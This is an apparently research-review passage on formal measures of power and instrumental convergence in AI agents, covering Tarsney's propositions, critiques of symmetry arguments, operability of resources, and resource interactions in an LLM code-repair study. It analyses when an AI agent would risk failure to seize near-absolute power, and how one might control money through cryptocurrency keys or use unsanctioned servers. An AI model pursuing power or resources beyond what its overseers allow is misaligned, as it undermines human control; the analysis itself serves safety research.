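Tarsney suggests that more of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, might expand an agent's lotteries in every direction. But he calls the connection between Proposition 2 and resource acquisition "a bit more tenuous" than the proposition's connections to survival and information, because it takes considerable idealisation to assume that generic resources help an agent whatever its ends are.

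Interiority is a strong assumption because it requires that the agent be able to use the resource to improve its prospects whatever its goals are. The report on towns A and B is readable and persuasive, but it fails this test because it doesn't help an agent that prefers B to A.

Survival and information are easier cases because the agent can usually ignore what it gains. Tarsney treats a destroyed agent as having only one lottery left. If the agent could have produced that lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can act as though it had not. These arguments also require some idealisation, but they need only inclusion, which a resource satisfies if the agent can set it aside and it makes at least one new lottery available.

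Tarsney concedes that both relations will rarely, if ever, rank the options in a real decision, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Marginal power gain avoids this problem only by leaving out what the agent gives up to get the resource.

Proposition 2 also assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes. An agent might object to the act of acquiring influence, for example by refusing to sway a council with advertising. Tarsney notes that if such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent. He thinks the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, since an agent with unknown preferences seems no more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it, but he leaves the question open.

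### Comparing different outcomes

If one agent can send the library only to A and another can send it to B or C, inclusion cannot rank them, because neither agent's set of outcomes contains the other's. Tarsney makes them comparable by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. If A and B are swapped in the first agent's set, its only outcome becomes B, which the second agent can also bring about, along with C.

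Permuted inclusion ranks t above t′ if L(t) contains a relabelled copy of L(t′) and at least one further lottery. In this example, a random agent without ties chooses the position with two towns two thirds of the time. However, permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent in general (Proposition 3). By symmetry, a set and its relabelled copy are equally attractive on average. Adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive, but it may not lead any more agents to choose it.

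Tarsney's counterexample has two paths. The upper path leads to A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. The lower path offers a choice between two lotteries, which give A, B and C these probabilities:

- 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6
- 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6

Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower path has more power by permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer A go up and agents that prefer B go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery benefits only agents that prefer B, which would go down even without it. An extra option can therefore raise the average value of a position without making a random agent more likely to choose that position.

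Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to lie inside L(t) without touching its boundary. Proposition 4 states that the ranking of t above t′ is then strictly but not absolutely convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer t′ to the copy as the copy to t′. Any agent that prefers the copy to t′ also prefers t to t′, because t contains the copy. Some other agents prefer t′ to the copy so slightly that the additional options in t lead them to prefer t, so a majority of agents prefer t. To show that such agents exist, Tarsney gradually blends a utility function that favours t′ with one that favours the copy. At some point in the blend the agent is indifferent, and just before that point it only slightly prefers t′ to the copy.

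The majority of agents that choose the path with more resources can be slim. Suppose one path gives an 80% chance of town A and 10% each for towns B and C. The other gives an 80% chance of B and 10% each for A and C, plus a budget that can shift up to 5 percentage points of probability between any two towns. If agents' utilities for the three towns are independent and uniformly distributed, about 52% of agents choose the path with the budget, because most care more about which of A and B is likely than about the small budget.

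Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the use of relabelled goals to predict behaviour. He directs this at the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but the objection applies to any argument that depends on symmetry. He describes someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the helper more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad argues that the same holds for a capable AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

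Thorstad's other example replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. One could then make AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad thinks that if this seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would value all those states much alike, we can learn little about ordinary shutdown from counting rearrangements either.

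These objections count against Propositions 3 and 4, whose proofs depend on symmetry, and against the three-quarters figure for the readable report. They do not affect Proposition 1, which requires only that some possible agents value the added lotteries, or Proposition 2, which requires only that the agent has some preference between outcomes. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* objects more generally that predicting bad outcomes from AI requires an assumption about how AI systems tend to select plans, as well as facts about which plans exist.

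### Why no ranking by power is complete

All four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked. A better definition cannot fill all these gaps, because no ranking that covers every pair of decision trees can be weakly convergent (Proposition 5).

To prove this, Tarsney constructs two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent. With three towns, the first position lets the agent veto one, leaving the other two with a 1/2 chance each. The second lets the agent petition for any one town, which raises that town's chance to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each.

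An "easy to please" agent finds most outcomes close to the best. If it values two towns at 1 and the third at 0, the veto guarantees it a utility of 1 and the petition gives it 4/5, so it takes the veto. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes close to the worst. If it values one town at 1 and the others at 0, the veto gives it 1/2 and the petition gives it 3/5, so it takes the petition.

A complete ranking must place either the veto or the petition at least as high as the other. If it places the veto at least as high, it fails for a distribution in which 99% of agents are hard to please, or very nearly so, and the other 1% have utilities spread over every possibility. This distribution can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions, but a random agent will almost certainly take the petition. If the ranking favours the petition, it similarly fails for a distribution of mostly easy-to-please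 agents.

Tarsney considers a natural candidate for a complete measure, which is the average, over every set of outcomes (such as "A or B"), of the highest probability the agent could give that set. The veto scores about 0.69 and the petition 0.65, against 0.5 for an agent with no influence. Hard-to-please agents would still choose the petition. POWER also gives a complete ranking, but only after someone chooses a distribution over goals.

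Compared with having no influence, the veto and the petition each expand the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, and they do so in every direction. The marginal power gain from either one is therefore positive for every agent with a preference, and a random agent would always take either one if it were offered alone and the agent gave up nothing for it. Which gain is larger depends on the agent's goals. With independent uniform utilities, the veto adds 0.125 to expected utility on average and the petition adds 0.1, and two thirds of agents prefer the veto.

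Agents with other preferences want other kinds of power. Tarsney describes an agent that values all but a few extreme outcomes about equally, and so wants to influence those few. An agent that finds half of all outcomes good and half bad mainly wants a good outcome, and cares less about which one. Predicting which resource an agent would choose may therefore require knowing a good deal about how it came to have its goals.

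### Absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. In the library example, an agent would have absolute power if the council let it choose the town. Its set of lotteries would fill the triangle, so it would include both the veto's set and the petition's. No agent, easy or hard to please, could do better with a different set.

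The less an agent expects to get without absolute power, the more it would risk to gain it. We can scale the agent's utilities so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome, an agent with expected utility v without absolute power will make the attempt when the probability of failure is below 1 − v. With equal chances of the three towns, a hard-to-please agent that values only one of them has v = 1/3 and would accept up to a 67% chance of failure. An easy-to-please agent that dislikes only one has v = 2/3 and would accept up to 33%. An agent that already expects 0.95 would accept only up to 5%.

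Tarsney grants that absolute power is an idealisation, and perhaps impossible if outcomes are described in enough detail. A driver with a truck can guarantee reaching any of the four places, but not reaching it in sunshine. However, small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to their expected utility, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Suppose an agent values the three towns at 1, 0.5 and 0. It would accept up to a 50% chance of failure in an attempt to gain full control, and up to about 49% in an attempt to gain a 98% chance of reaching whichever town it chooses.

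Tarsney thinks that how well instrumental convergence predicts the behaviour of future AI agents depends on the opportunities they will have. If their capabilities give them a good chance of near-absolute power, most agents that maximise expected utility will find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying. In a world like the present one, however, even the most powerful people have rivals, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world we may learn relatively little about what AI agents will do from knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

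## Operability: having a resource and being able to use it

Every calculation about the truck so far has depended on assuming that one neighbour can drive and the other cannot. POWER and Tarsney's sets of lotteries take such facts as given. Philosophers and economists studied the difference between having a thing and being able to use it long before anyone applied it to AI systems.

### Older accounts of the distinction

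In his 1987 book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, the political philosopher Peter Morriss criticised equating power with resources, which he called the vehicle fallacy. The vehicle of a power is whatever gives a thing that power, as alcohol gives whisky the power to intoxicate. An analyst who measures an army's strength by counting its tanks makes this mistake, because tanks are of little use without trained crews. Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what a person can do in general, from ableness, which is what she can do in her actual circumstances. For example, a trained truck driver without a truck has the ability to drive one but not the ableness.

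Dowding (2008) replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on how it is distributed. Ten thousand dollars makes someone powerful in a village where nobody else has any money, but not among millionaires. By the same reasoning, "a truck whose owner can drive it" could count as a resource, and that resource does give power. Dowding and Morriss then differ mainly over whether the description of a resource should include the relation. Marginal power gain keeps resources and capabilities separate, which makes it easier to see why the same truck adds more power for one owner than for another.

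The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used a similar distinction to compare how well off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines his term "conversion factor" as the degree to which a person can turn a resource into a functioning, such as being well fed or moving around. A bicycle gives far more mobility to someone who learned to cycle as a child than to someone who never learned. Conversion also depends on the surroundings. Good roads make a bicycle more useful, and a custom against women cycling makes it less useful to women. Sen uses "capability" to mean a real opportunity to do or be something, which depends on both the person's resources and their conversion factors. A skill such as cycling, which is a capability in the narrower sense of P(R, C), is only one source of that opportunity.

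Leßmann illustrates the formal version of Sen's idea with the functioning of moving about. The budget set X contains everything a person can obtain, such as a bicycle or the bus fare. The set F contains the ways in which she is able to use things, such as riding a bicycle or taking a bus. In symbols, what she can achieve is

Q = { f(x) : x in X, f in F }

where f(x) is the result of using x in the way f. Adding a truck to X adds nothing to Q if F contains no way of using it. According to the Stanford entry, resources are therefore a reliable proxy for people's opportunities only if everyone can convert them equally well. The same condition applies to anyone who estimates an AI system's power by adding up its processors and money.

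In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose distinguished a firm's resources from the services the firm gets out of them. According to *Edith T. Penrose* (Pattit, Pattit and Spender, 2024), mainstream economists equate the two, and so treat economic activity as moving fixed resources around. Penrose thought that a firm could also grow by finding new services in what it already owned. She observed that experience and knowledge change which services a resource can provide (quoted in Kor and Mahoney, 2004). But managers can only learn so fast, and this limits how fast the firm can grow. For example, a second factory adds little while nobody has the time or knowledge to run it.

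Penrose offered no measure of managers' ability to turn resources into services. Pattit and colleagues discuss the charge that her theory is circular, since a resource might just be whatever made a firm grow. Carlsmith defines power as what helps agents achieve their objectives, which carries a similar risk. To avoid it, one has to establish what an agent can do with a resource without relying on whether the agent later succeeds.

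### A formal model of gains from new procedures

Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, gives Sen's idea a form close to marginal power gain. In his model, agent i has a set K of procedures, each of which turns one state of the world into another. One procedure might be walking to an ice cream shop. The agent can carry out procedures one after another, so K also contains every sequence she can build from the basic ones. If v(i, w) is the value to her of world w, the best she can achieve from w is

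V(i, w, K) = max over f in K of v(i, f(w))

and her gain from an additional procedure b is

G(i, w, b) = V(i, w, K with b) − V(i, w, K)

Suppose the shop is too far to walk to, and the city opens a bus line. The agent can use the bus line because she can already walk to the stop. Parikh notes that the bus line would do little for someone with a car, and that a new petrol station would not help a poor person without a car.

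G measures the gain for an agent with particular preferences. Suppose a driver values the near place at 0.4 and the three far places at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The truck raises the best value within her reach from 0.4 to 0.9, so her gain is 0.5. A driver who likes the near place best gains nothing from the truck. Measuring power would require averaging these gains over many possible preferences, as POWER does.

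Parikh's model also adds procedures rather than objects. He treats the bus line as usable from the start and doesn't model how having a truck lets someone get around. The neighbour who cannot drive can't use the truck to get around, so it never adds a procedure to K.

Parikh writes that V increases when an agent gets a larger set of procedures, but V may stay the same. Even if V rises, an AI system's learned policy may fail to use the new options well, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

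### What operability consists of

Operability here means the degree to which a given agent can use a resource it holds. The closest established term is Sen's conversion factor, which is narrower because it concerns people and particular functionings rather than any agent and its goals in general.

One way to measure operability is to divide the agent's marginal power gain by the gain of an otherwise identical agent that could use the resource fully. The result is 0 for the neighbour who cannot drive and 1 for the one who can. Suppose the second neighbour's licence does not cover the only road to one of the three far places, so she can take the truck to only two of them. If exactly one of the four places is valuable, she gains 0.5 out of a possible 0.75, and the truck's operability for her is about 0.67. If the values are independent and uniform, she gains 0.25 out of a possible 0.3, and the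 operability is about 0.83. The ratio therefore depends on the distribution of goals as well as on the agent and the truck.

Using a resource generally takes physical access, permission or legal standing, knowledge, an interface (some means of acting on the resource) and enough time. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 processors to search for new battery materials. If the agent lacks any one of these five things, the processors could sit idle.

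| Component | Why the truck might stay parked | Why the processors might stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | It is in a locked garage | They are on a network that the agent's machine cannot reach |
| Permission or legal standing | Its owner has no driving licence | The company has not authorised the agent to start jobs |
| Knowledge | Its owner never learned to drive | The agent cannot work out how to divide the search between processors |
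| Interface | Its owner cannot reach the pedals | The agent can only write text, and no software turns the text into jobs |
| Time | The drive takes longer than its owner has | The agent has the processors for an hour, but the search takes a week |

Each missing component calls for a different remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person starving in a village where food is abundant. She may have nothing to exchange for the food, no legal claim to it, or intestinal parasites that consume it before she can benefit. More food in the village would not solve any of these problems. Similarly, better documentation would help an AI agent that doesn't know how to divide up its search, but not one that cannot reach the network.

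Permission differs from the other components because an agent can sometimes act without it. Parikh treats a law as removing procedures from an agent's set, but his example of a car sale shows that this depends on enforcement. Sona offers Ravi a car for $600. It is worth $900 to him, so he gains $300 by buying it. If Ravi acquires a gun and threatens Sona, he can take the car for nothing and gain $900. Parikh says the legal system restores the honest sale only if threatening her is worth less than $300 to Ravi after accounting for the punishment. The expected punishment must therefore cost him more than $600. A $1,000 fine would be enough only if the chance of having to pay it were above 60%.

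A rule against using a server reduces the server's operability for an AI agent if the agent follows the rule or access controls enforce it. Otherwise, the server adds to what the agent can do, even though nobody has approved its use.

Time also limits which uses an agent can combine. The Stanford entry gives the case of a poor single parent who could hold a job or look after her children at home, but not both. An AI agent might likewise have enough processor time for either of two searches but not both. Assuming it could do everything on a list of possible uses would overstate its power.

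### Policies that exist and policies an agent can find

Knowledge is especially hard to build into a measure such as POWER, because POWER is calculated from the best policy that exists, whether or not the agent knows about it. TurnTrout gave the example of a prisoner whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Human brains are not secure systems, so TurnTrout thought there was probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate the soldiers who saw it. An optimal policy would start with those twitches and then pursue whatever goal the prisoner had. The prisoner's average optimal value is therefore still high, even though he does not know which twitches to make.

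One policy available to anyone buying a lottery ticket is to choose the winning one, but Turner and colleagues think it would be a mistake to say the buyer has the power to win reliably.

TurnTrout's preferred solution is to ask how well *this* agent could achieve many goals, given the way it actually chooses what to do. Turner and colleagues formalise this with a function called pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy. Informally, it is the best policy the agent knows about. For a discount rate between 0 and 1, their definition amounts to

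POWER^pol_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[V^pol(G,γ)_G(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state after the agent's first action. The average covers the possible goals G, the agent's choice of action and the chance events that determine s′. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result equals ordinary POWER.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions end in state 1 and half in state 2. On the right, one action ends in state 3, another ends in state 4, and all the rest end in state 5. An agent that explores at random will soon learn how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to states 3 and 4.

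If the agent cares about long-run reward, and each final state has an independent reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power depends on what it knows as follows:

| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power on the left | Power on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach states 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five states | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

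Ordinary POWER, in the last row, is higher on the right, which has three final states. But the agent that knows only three routes has more power on the left, because it can reach both final states there and only one on the right. The first column also shows that an agent can gain power by learning, without acquiring any resource.

On this definition, a resource can reduce an agent's power even if the agent is free to ignore it. Suppose the neighbour who cannot drive wrongly believes that she can, and the four places have independent uniform values. On foot, her power is 0.5. With a truck, she sets off for a far place whenever one is best for her, which is three quarters of the time. She arrives in one attempt out of five and otherwise ends up in a ditch worth 0. Her power is then 0.32, so the truck's marginal gain is −0.18. POWER cannot measure this loss, because an optimal policy would use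 the truck only when it helped.

At TurnTrout's talk, audience member Daniel Filan questioned whether agents are functions that turn goals into policies. A program that has learned to play an Atari game just plays the game, and there may be no obvious way to give it a different goal. TurnTrout agreed that this would be a serious problem for calculating a system's power, but thought the abstraction was still useful for understanding what people mean by power. The abstraction fits a language-model agent better than a game-playing program, since a user can give the agent many different objectives in words.

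Another listener, Ben Pace, asked how to tell which policies a particular agent can find. TurnTrout suggested limiting the algorithm's experience or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer. For a system that follows instructions, one could estimate the gain by giving it a wide range of tasks with and without the resource and comparing the results. The estimate would apply to the tasks and time limits used, and it could be too low if a different prompt would have led the system to a better policy.

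### A safe with a six-digit code

Suppose the keys to the truck are in a safe with a six-digit code, and the neighbour who can drive may try 100 of the million possible codes before the lock jams for good. One possible policy is to enter the right code on the first attempt, so her POWER is almost as high as if she already had the truck. But she doesn't know the code, and 100 different blind guesses will succeed in only one case out of 10,000. If exactly one of the four places is valuable, access to the safe adds 0.75 to her POWER, ignoring the delay, but only 0.000075 to her power in practice.

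One way to fix this example is to have the model pick one of the million codes at random at the start and hide it from the driver, rather than treat the code as a known feature of the environment. Her policy can then depend only on what she has observed. Any 100 different guesses are equally likely to include the code, so even an optimal policy opens the safe in only one case out of 10,000. The optimal value is now realistic because the policy can no longer use information the driver lacks.

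This solution doesn't work if the code follows from public facts. Suppose a plate on the safe displays a very large number that is the product of two primes, and the code is six digits from the middle of the smaller prime. The driver could find the code by factoring the number, but her computer would need a thousand years to do it, so in practice she is still guessing. Yet the model contains no unobserved fact that could represent her ignorance, because she can see the number and knows the rule. In standard probability theory, anything that follows logically from what an agent is certain of has a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore be certain of the code, and the optimal policy for someone who sees the number is to enter that code.

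Limiting how much computation a policy may use does not help either. If the code is 482913, "enter 482913" is a policy that takes almost no computation. The difficult part is discovering that it is the right policy among a million similar ones. A realistic limit has to cover the search for a policy as well as its execution. Arbital's findable policies are those the agent can both discover and carry out. The pol function meets the same requirement by counting only policies that the agent's own way of choosing produces.

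The safe also raises a difficulty for Tarsney, who says an agent gains information when it becomes able to extract more from the evidence it already has. If the driver learned a much faster way to factor numbers, she would gain a lottery in which the safe is certain to open. But a decision tree with a separate branch for each code, and no uncertainty about which code is right, contains that lottery even before she learns the method. To represent the improvement as a gain, the modeller has to treat the code as if it had been picked by chance. That gives the right prediction, but only because the modeller already knows what the driver can't calculate.

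Findability also depends on how long the agent has. If the lock never jammed and the driver entered one new code every second, she would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success after 100 seconds and about a 9% chance after a day. She would have tried every code within 12 days. The amount of power the safe adds is therefore defined only for a given time limit.

### Trade as indirect use

An agent that cannot operate a resource may be able to trade it for something it can use. Suppose the neighbour who cannot drive could sell the truck for enough to pay for a taxi to any one of the four places. If exactly one of them is valuable, she gains 0.75 from the truck, as much as the driver does. If she has only a 60% chance of finding a buyer in time, she gains 0.45.

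Selling the truck and hiring a taxi is a sequence of procedures, like walking to a bus stop and taking the bus, and each step has its own conditions. The neighbour needs the right to sell the truck, a way to reach a buyer and enough knowledge to agree a reasonable price. The price also depends on what other people have, as Dowding's point about money implies, so a truck is worth less in a town where everybody is trying to sell one.

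If an agent could buy anything it wanted, the amount of money it had would be a good measure of its power. *Three Notions of "Power"* by John Wentworth discusses why this is roughly true in some settings and false in others. When many agents trade many goods, there is usually a way to transfer a little value from any one agent to any other. Each agent's position can then be summarized by a single budget, which Wentworth calls bargaining power. His example is Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Systrom presumably had a great deal of money, but few people took orders from him.

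Wentworth calls the kind of power that makes others submit "dominance". Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had it over a vast empire. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than their own. Wentworth takes this to suggest that the emperor's authority did not give him much bargaining power.

His third notion is the ability to get what one actually wants. In 1774, when smallpox was spreading through England, a farmer named Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who caught it were then immune to smallpox. Edward Jenner popularised the technique about 20 years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year as Jesty's experiment, despite his wealth and authority. He could not simply have paid for what Jesty did, because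 hardly anyone knew how to do it, and most buyers could not have told a real method from the many fakes.

What money can buy thus depends partly on what the buyer can check. The driver could pay someone with a much faster computer to factor the number on the safe, and she could confirm the answer with one multiplication. Someone buying a smallpox remedy in 1774 had no such test. An AI agent with a large budget may gain a lot from buying software it can test, and much less from buying advice it cannot evaluate.

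Abilities are usually less versatile than money. For example, an ability to immunise people against smallpox does not easily turn into an ability to prove theorems. Wentworth suggests that skill at solving poorly understood problems might be an exception, because many of the steps that nobody can outsource involve such problems. This skill would be especially useful to an agent that already had money, since it would help with things money cannot buy.

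Wentworth guesses that power for a highly capable AI system would look more like bargaining power or getting what it wants than like dominance, which he regards as a simple product of evolution that helps animals avoid costly fights. A reader commenting on the essay disagrees, arguing that dominance will remain crucial because defence, law and taxation rest on it, and that insight will be less of a bottleneck once intelligence is very cheap. The point about law is hard to dismiss, since money is of little use to an agent if others can take it or refuse to accept it.

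### What an AI system needs in order to own or spend

In law, an owner has to be a person, and as of 2026 that generally means a human being or an organisation such as a company. An AI system would need legal personality, the status of a person in law, to own money, sign a contract in its own name, or sue a supplier that failed to deliver.

Spending money requires much less. A company can give an AI agent access to an account or a payment card, and the agent can then buy things on the company's behalf. The company still owns the money, is generally responsible for the purchases and can withdraw the agent's access. The agent's power depends on the terms of that access as well as the balance. If the account contains $10,000 but the agent may spend only $100 at a time, it cannot buy a $400 plane ticket without approval.

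An AI system could also control money without owning it or having anyone's permission. A cryptocurrency network typically accepts a payment if it is signed with the right secret key, whether or not a person signed it. A system that obtained a key could therefore make payments even if no court would recognise it as the owner. However, many sellers want proof of identity or a customer they could take to court, so the system would need a person or company to buy from them on its behalf. That intermediary could refuse, charge a high price or keep the money, and the system could not sue to get it back. The system might therefore be able to buy a few hours of computing from a seller that doesn't check identity, but not lease a data centre, even if it had enough money to do so.

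## Complements, substitutes and thresholds

An AI system with money but no willing seller can buy nothing, and a willing seller is of no use to a system without money. Having both adds more power than the two separate gains put together. The difference is the interaction between them. For any two things r and k, each of which may be a resource or a capability:

Interaction of r and k = P(both) − P(r) − P(k) + P(neither)

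P(r) is the agent's power if it has r but not k, with everything else about the agent held fixed. When exactly one of the four places is valuable, the interaction between the truck and the skill to drive it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The interaction between r and k is the amount by which having k raises the marginal gain from r. It is also the amount by which having r raises the marginal gain from k, because both calculations use the same four terms. Two things are complements if their interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

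As an example of substitutes, suppose the driver's truck is in a locked garage that either of two keys can open. Without a key, she can only walk to the near place. With either key, she can reach all four places, and the other key adds nothing. The interaction between the keys is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75.

Whether two resources are complements can depend on the measure of power. Suppose a truck lets a driver reach one more place by road, and a ferry ticket lets her reach an island's harbour. With both, she can also take the truck across and drive to the far side of the island. She can therefore reach one place with neither, two with only one of them, and four with both.

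| Measure of power | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one place is valuable | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Values are independent and uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With uniform values, each extra place adds less than the one before, and this outweighs the benefit of combining the truck and the ticket. Empowerment counts doublings, and each item doubles the number of places she can reach whether or not she has the other, so it adds the same amount of empowerment either way. In the ordinary truck example, neither the truck nor the skill adds any places on its own, so they are complements under any measure that rises when an agent can reach more places.

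### Averaging over bundles

Because resources interact, the value of one depends on which others the agent already has. If the neighbour who cannot drive buys a truck and takes driving lessons, whichever comes first adds nothing to her power and the second adds 0.75.

Game theorists have two standard ways of averaging over such cases. Let v(T) be the agent's power with a bundle T of the things in question. With n things in total, the Banzhaf value of X averages its marginal gain equally over every bundle of the others:

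β(X) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_T [v(T with X) − v(T)]

The Shapley value averages instead over every order in which the agent could acquire the n things. This gives a bundle of size |T| a different weight:

φ(X) = Σ_T [|T|! · (n − 1 − |T|)! / n!] · [v(T with X) − v(T)]

With only two things, the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas both give the truck and the skill 0.375 each. If the truck also needs fuel, which the agent may lack, the truck adds 0.75 only when the agent has both the skill and fuel. That is one of the four possible combinations of the other two things, so the truck's Banzhaf value is 0.1875. The truck comes last in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The three Shapley values add up to the whole gain of 0.75, but the three Banzhaf values add up to only about 0.56.

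Neither average distinguishes complements from substitutes. Each of the two garage keys has a value of 0.375, as do the truck and the skill. But a driver who has one key gains nothing from the other, while someone who can already drive gains the full 0.75 from a truck. An agent deciding what to acquire needs to know the marginal gain given what it already has. An average is more useful to someone comparing resources without knowing what else their owners will have.

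### Votes and thresholds

Political scientists use both averages to measure voting power. As De Luca (2025) explains in *Mapping Power Relations*, both compare what happens with what would have happened if a given player had been absent. In a vote, a player makes a difference only if a coalition wins with that player and loses without them.

In 1958 the Council of the European Economic Community had six members. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Community's Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could be decisive only if the countries already in favour had exactly 11 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg was decisive in none of the 32 possible coalitions of the other five, despite having about 6% of the votes.

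If Luxembourg had had a second vote, with the quota still at 12, it would have been decisive whenever the others had 10 votes. That takes two of the three large countries and one of the two middle-sized ones, which can happen in six ways. More votes would have continued to help unevenly:

| Votes for Luxembourg | Coalitions in which it is decisive, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 |
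| 4 | 12 |

Near a threshold, units of the same resource can be complements or substitutes. If Luxembourg has no votes, two additional votes are complements, because neither adds any power without the other. If it already has one vote, two more are substitutes, because either one makes it decisive in six coalitions and having both doesn't increase that number.

The count treats all 32 coalitions as equally likely, although governments do not form alliances at random. Assigning probabilities to coalitions is much like choosing a distribution over goals. If France and Italy always voted on opposite sides, for instance, some of the six coalitions would never form. Luxembourg's single vote, however, could not have been decisive under any assumption about alliances.

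Computing hardware can have thresholds too. If an AI model needs eight processors to fit in memory, an agent can run it only after acquiring the eighth. The first seven might still be useful for smaller models or for sale, but the number of processors an agent has is a poor guide to how much the next one adds.

### What helps a stuck AI agent

Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, measured interactions between resources directly. They collected 194 faulty programs that a small language model, Qwen3-4B, had written for short coding exercises. They then gave copies of each faulty program to six models, with every combination of three resources, and each model had one chance to rewrite it. The resources were:

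- Computation: the model could first write a diagnosis and a plan of up to 2,048 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process), but could not run or edit anything.
- Information: the model received a short specification of what the program had to do, including unusual cases. Another model had written it from the correct solution, and a filter rejected drafts that contained solution code or test values.
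- Feedback: the model saw the results of running the faulty program on public tests, with up to five failing inputs and the outputs they should have produced.

Three resources make eight possible bundles, counting the empty one. Each score below is the average share of tests the rewritten programs passed in a separate, hidden set.

| Resources supplied | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
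|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.448 | 0.535 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.817 |
| Feedback | 0.389 | 0.526 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Information | 0.418 | 0.627 | 0.725 | 0.856 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| Computation | 0.499 | 0.616 | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.840 |
| Information and feedback | 0.517 | 0.657 | 0.749 | 0.851 | 0.910 | 0.906 |
| Computation and feedback | 0.481 | 0.616 | 0.713 | 0.828 | 0.865 | 0.853 |
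| Computation and information | 0.608 | 0.734 | 0.801 | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.893 |
| All three | 0.597 | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 0.898 |

For Qwen3-14B, information alone adds 0.179 and computation alone adds 0.168. Together they add 0.286, which is less than the sum of 0.347, so the interaction is about −0.06. When the model also has feedback, the interaction between information and computation is about −0.02. Lyu and colleagues report the average of these two interactions, −0.039. The next table gives each resource's Banzhaf value and each pair's average interaction.

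| Model | Computation | Information | Feedback | Computation × information | Computation × feedback | Information × feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.131 | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.008 | −0.090 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.136 | 0.026 | −0.039 | −0.056 | −0.027 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.101 | 0.129 | 0.033 | −0.059 | −0.045 | −0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.012 | −0.041 | −0.004 | −0.023 |
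| GPT-5.6 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.019 | −0.026 | −0.002 | −0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.007 | −0.035 | 0.004 | −0.009 |

Information has the highest value for every model except the smallest. This value depends on its content, because when Lyu and colleagues replaced the specification with irrelevant text of the same length, the two models they tested did no better than with nothing. Shapley values rank the resources in the same order as the Banzhaf values and differ from them by at most 0.006.

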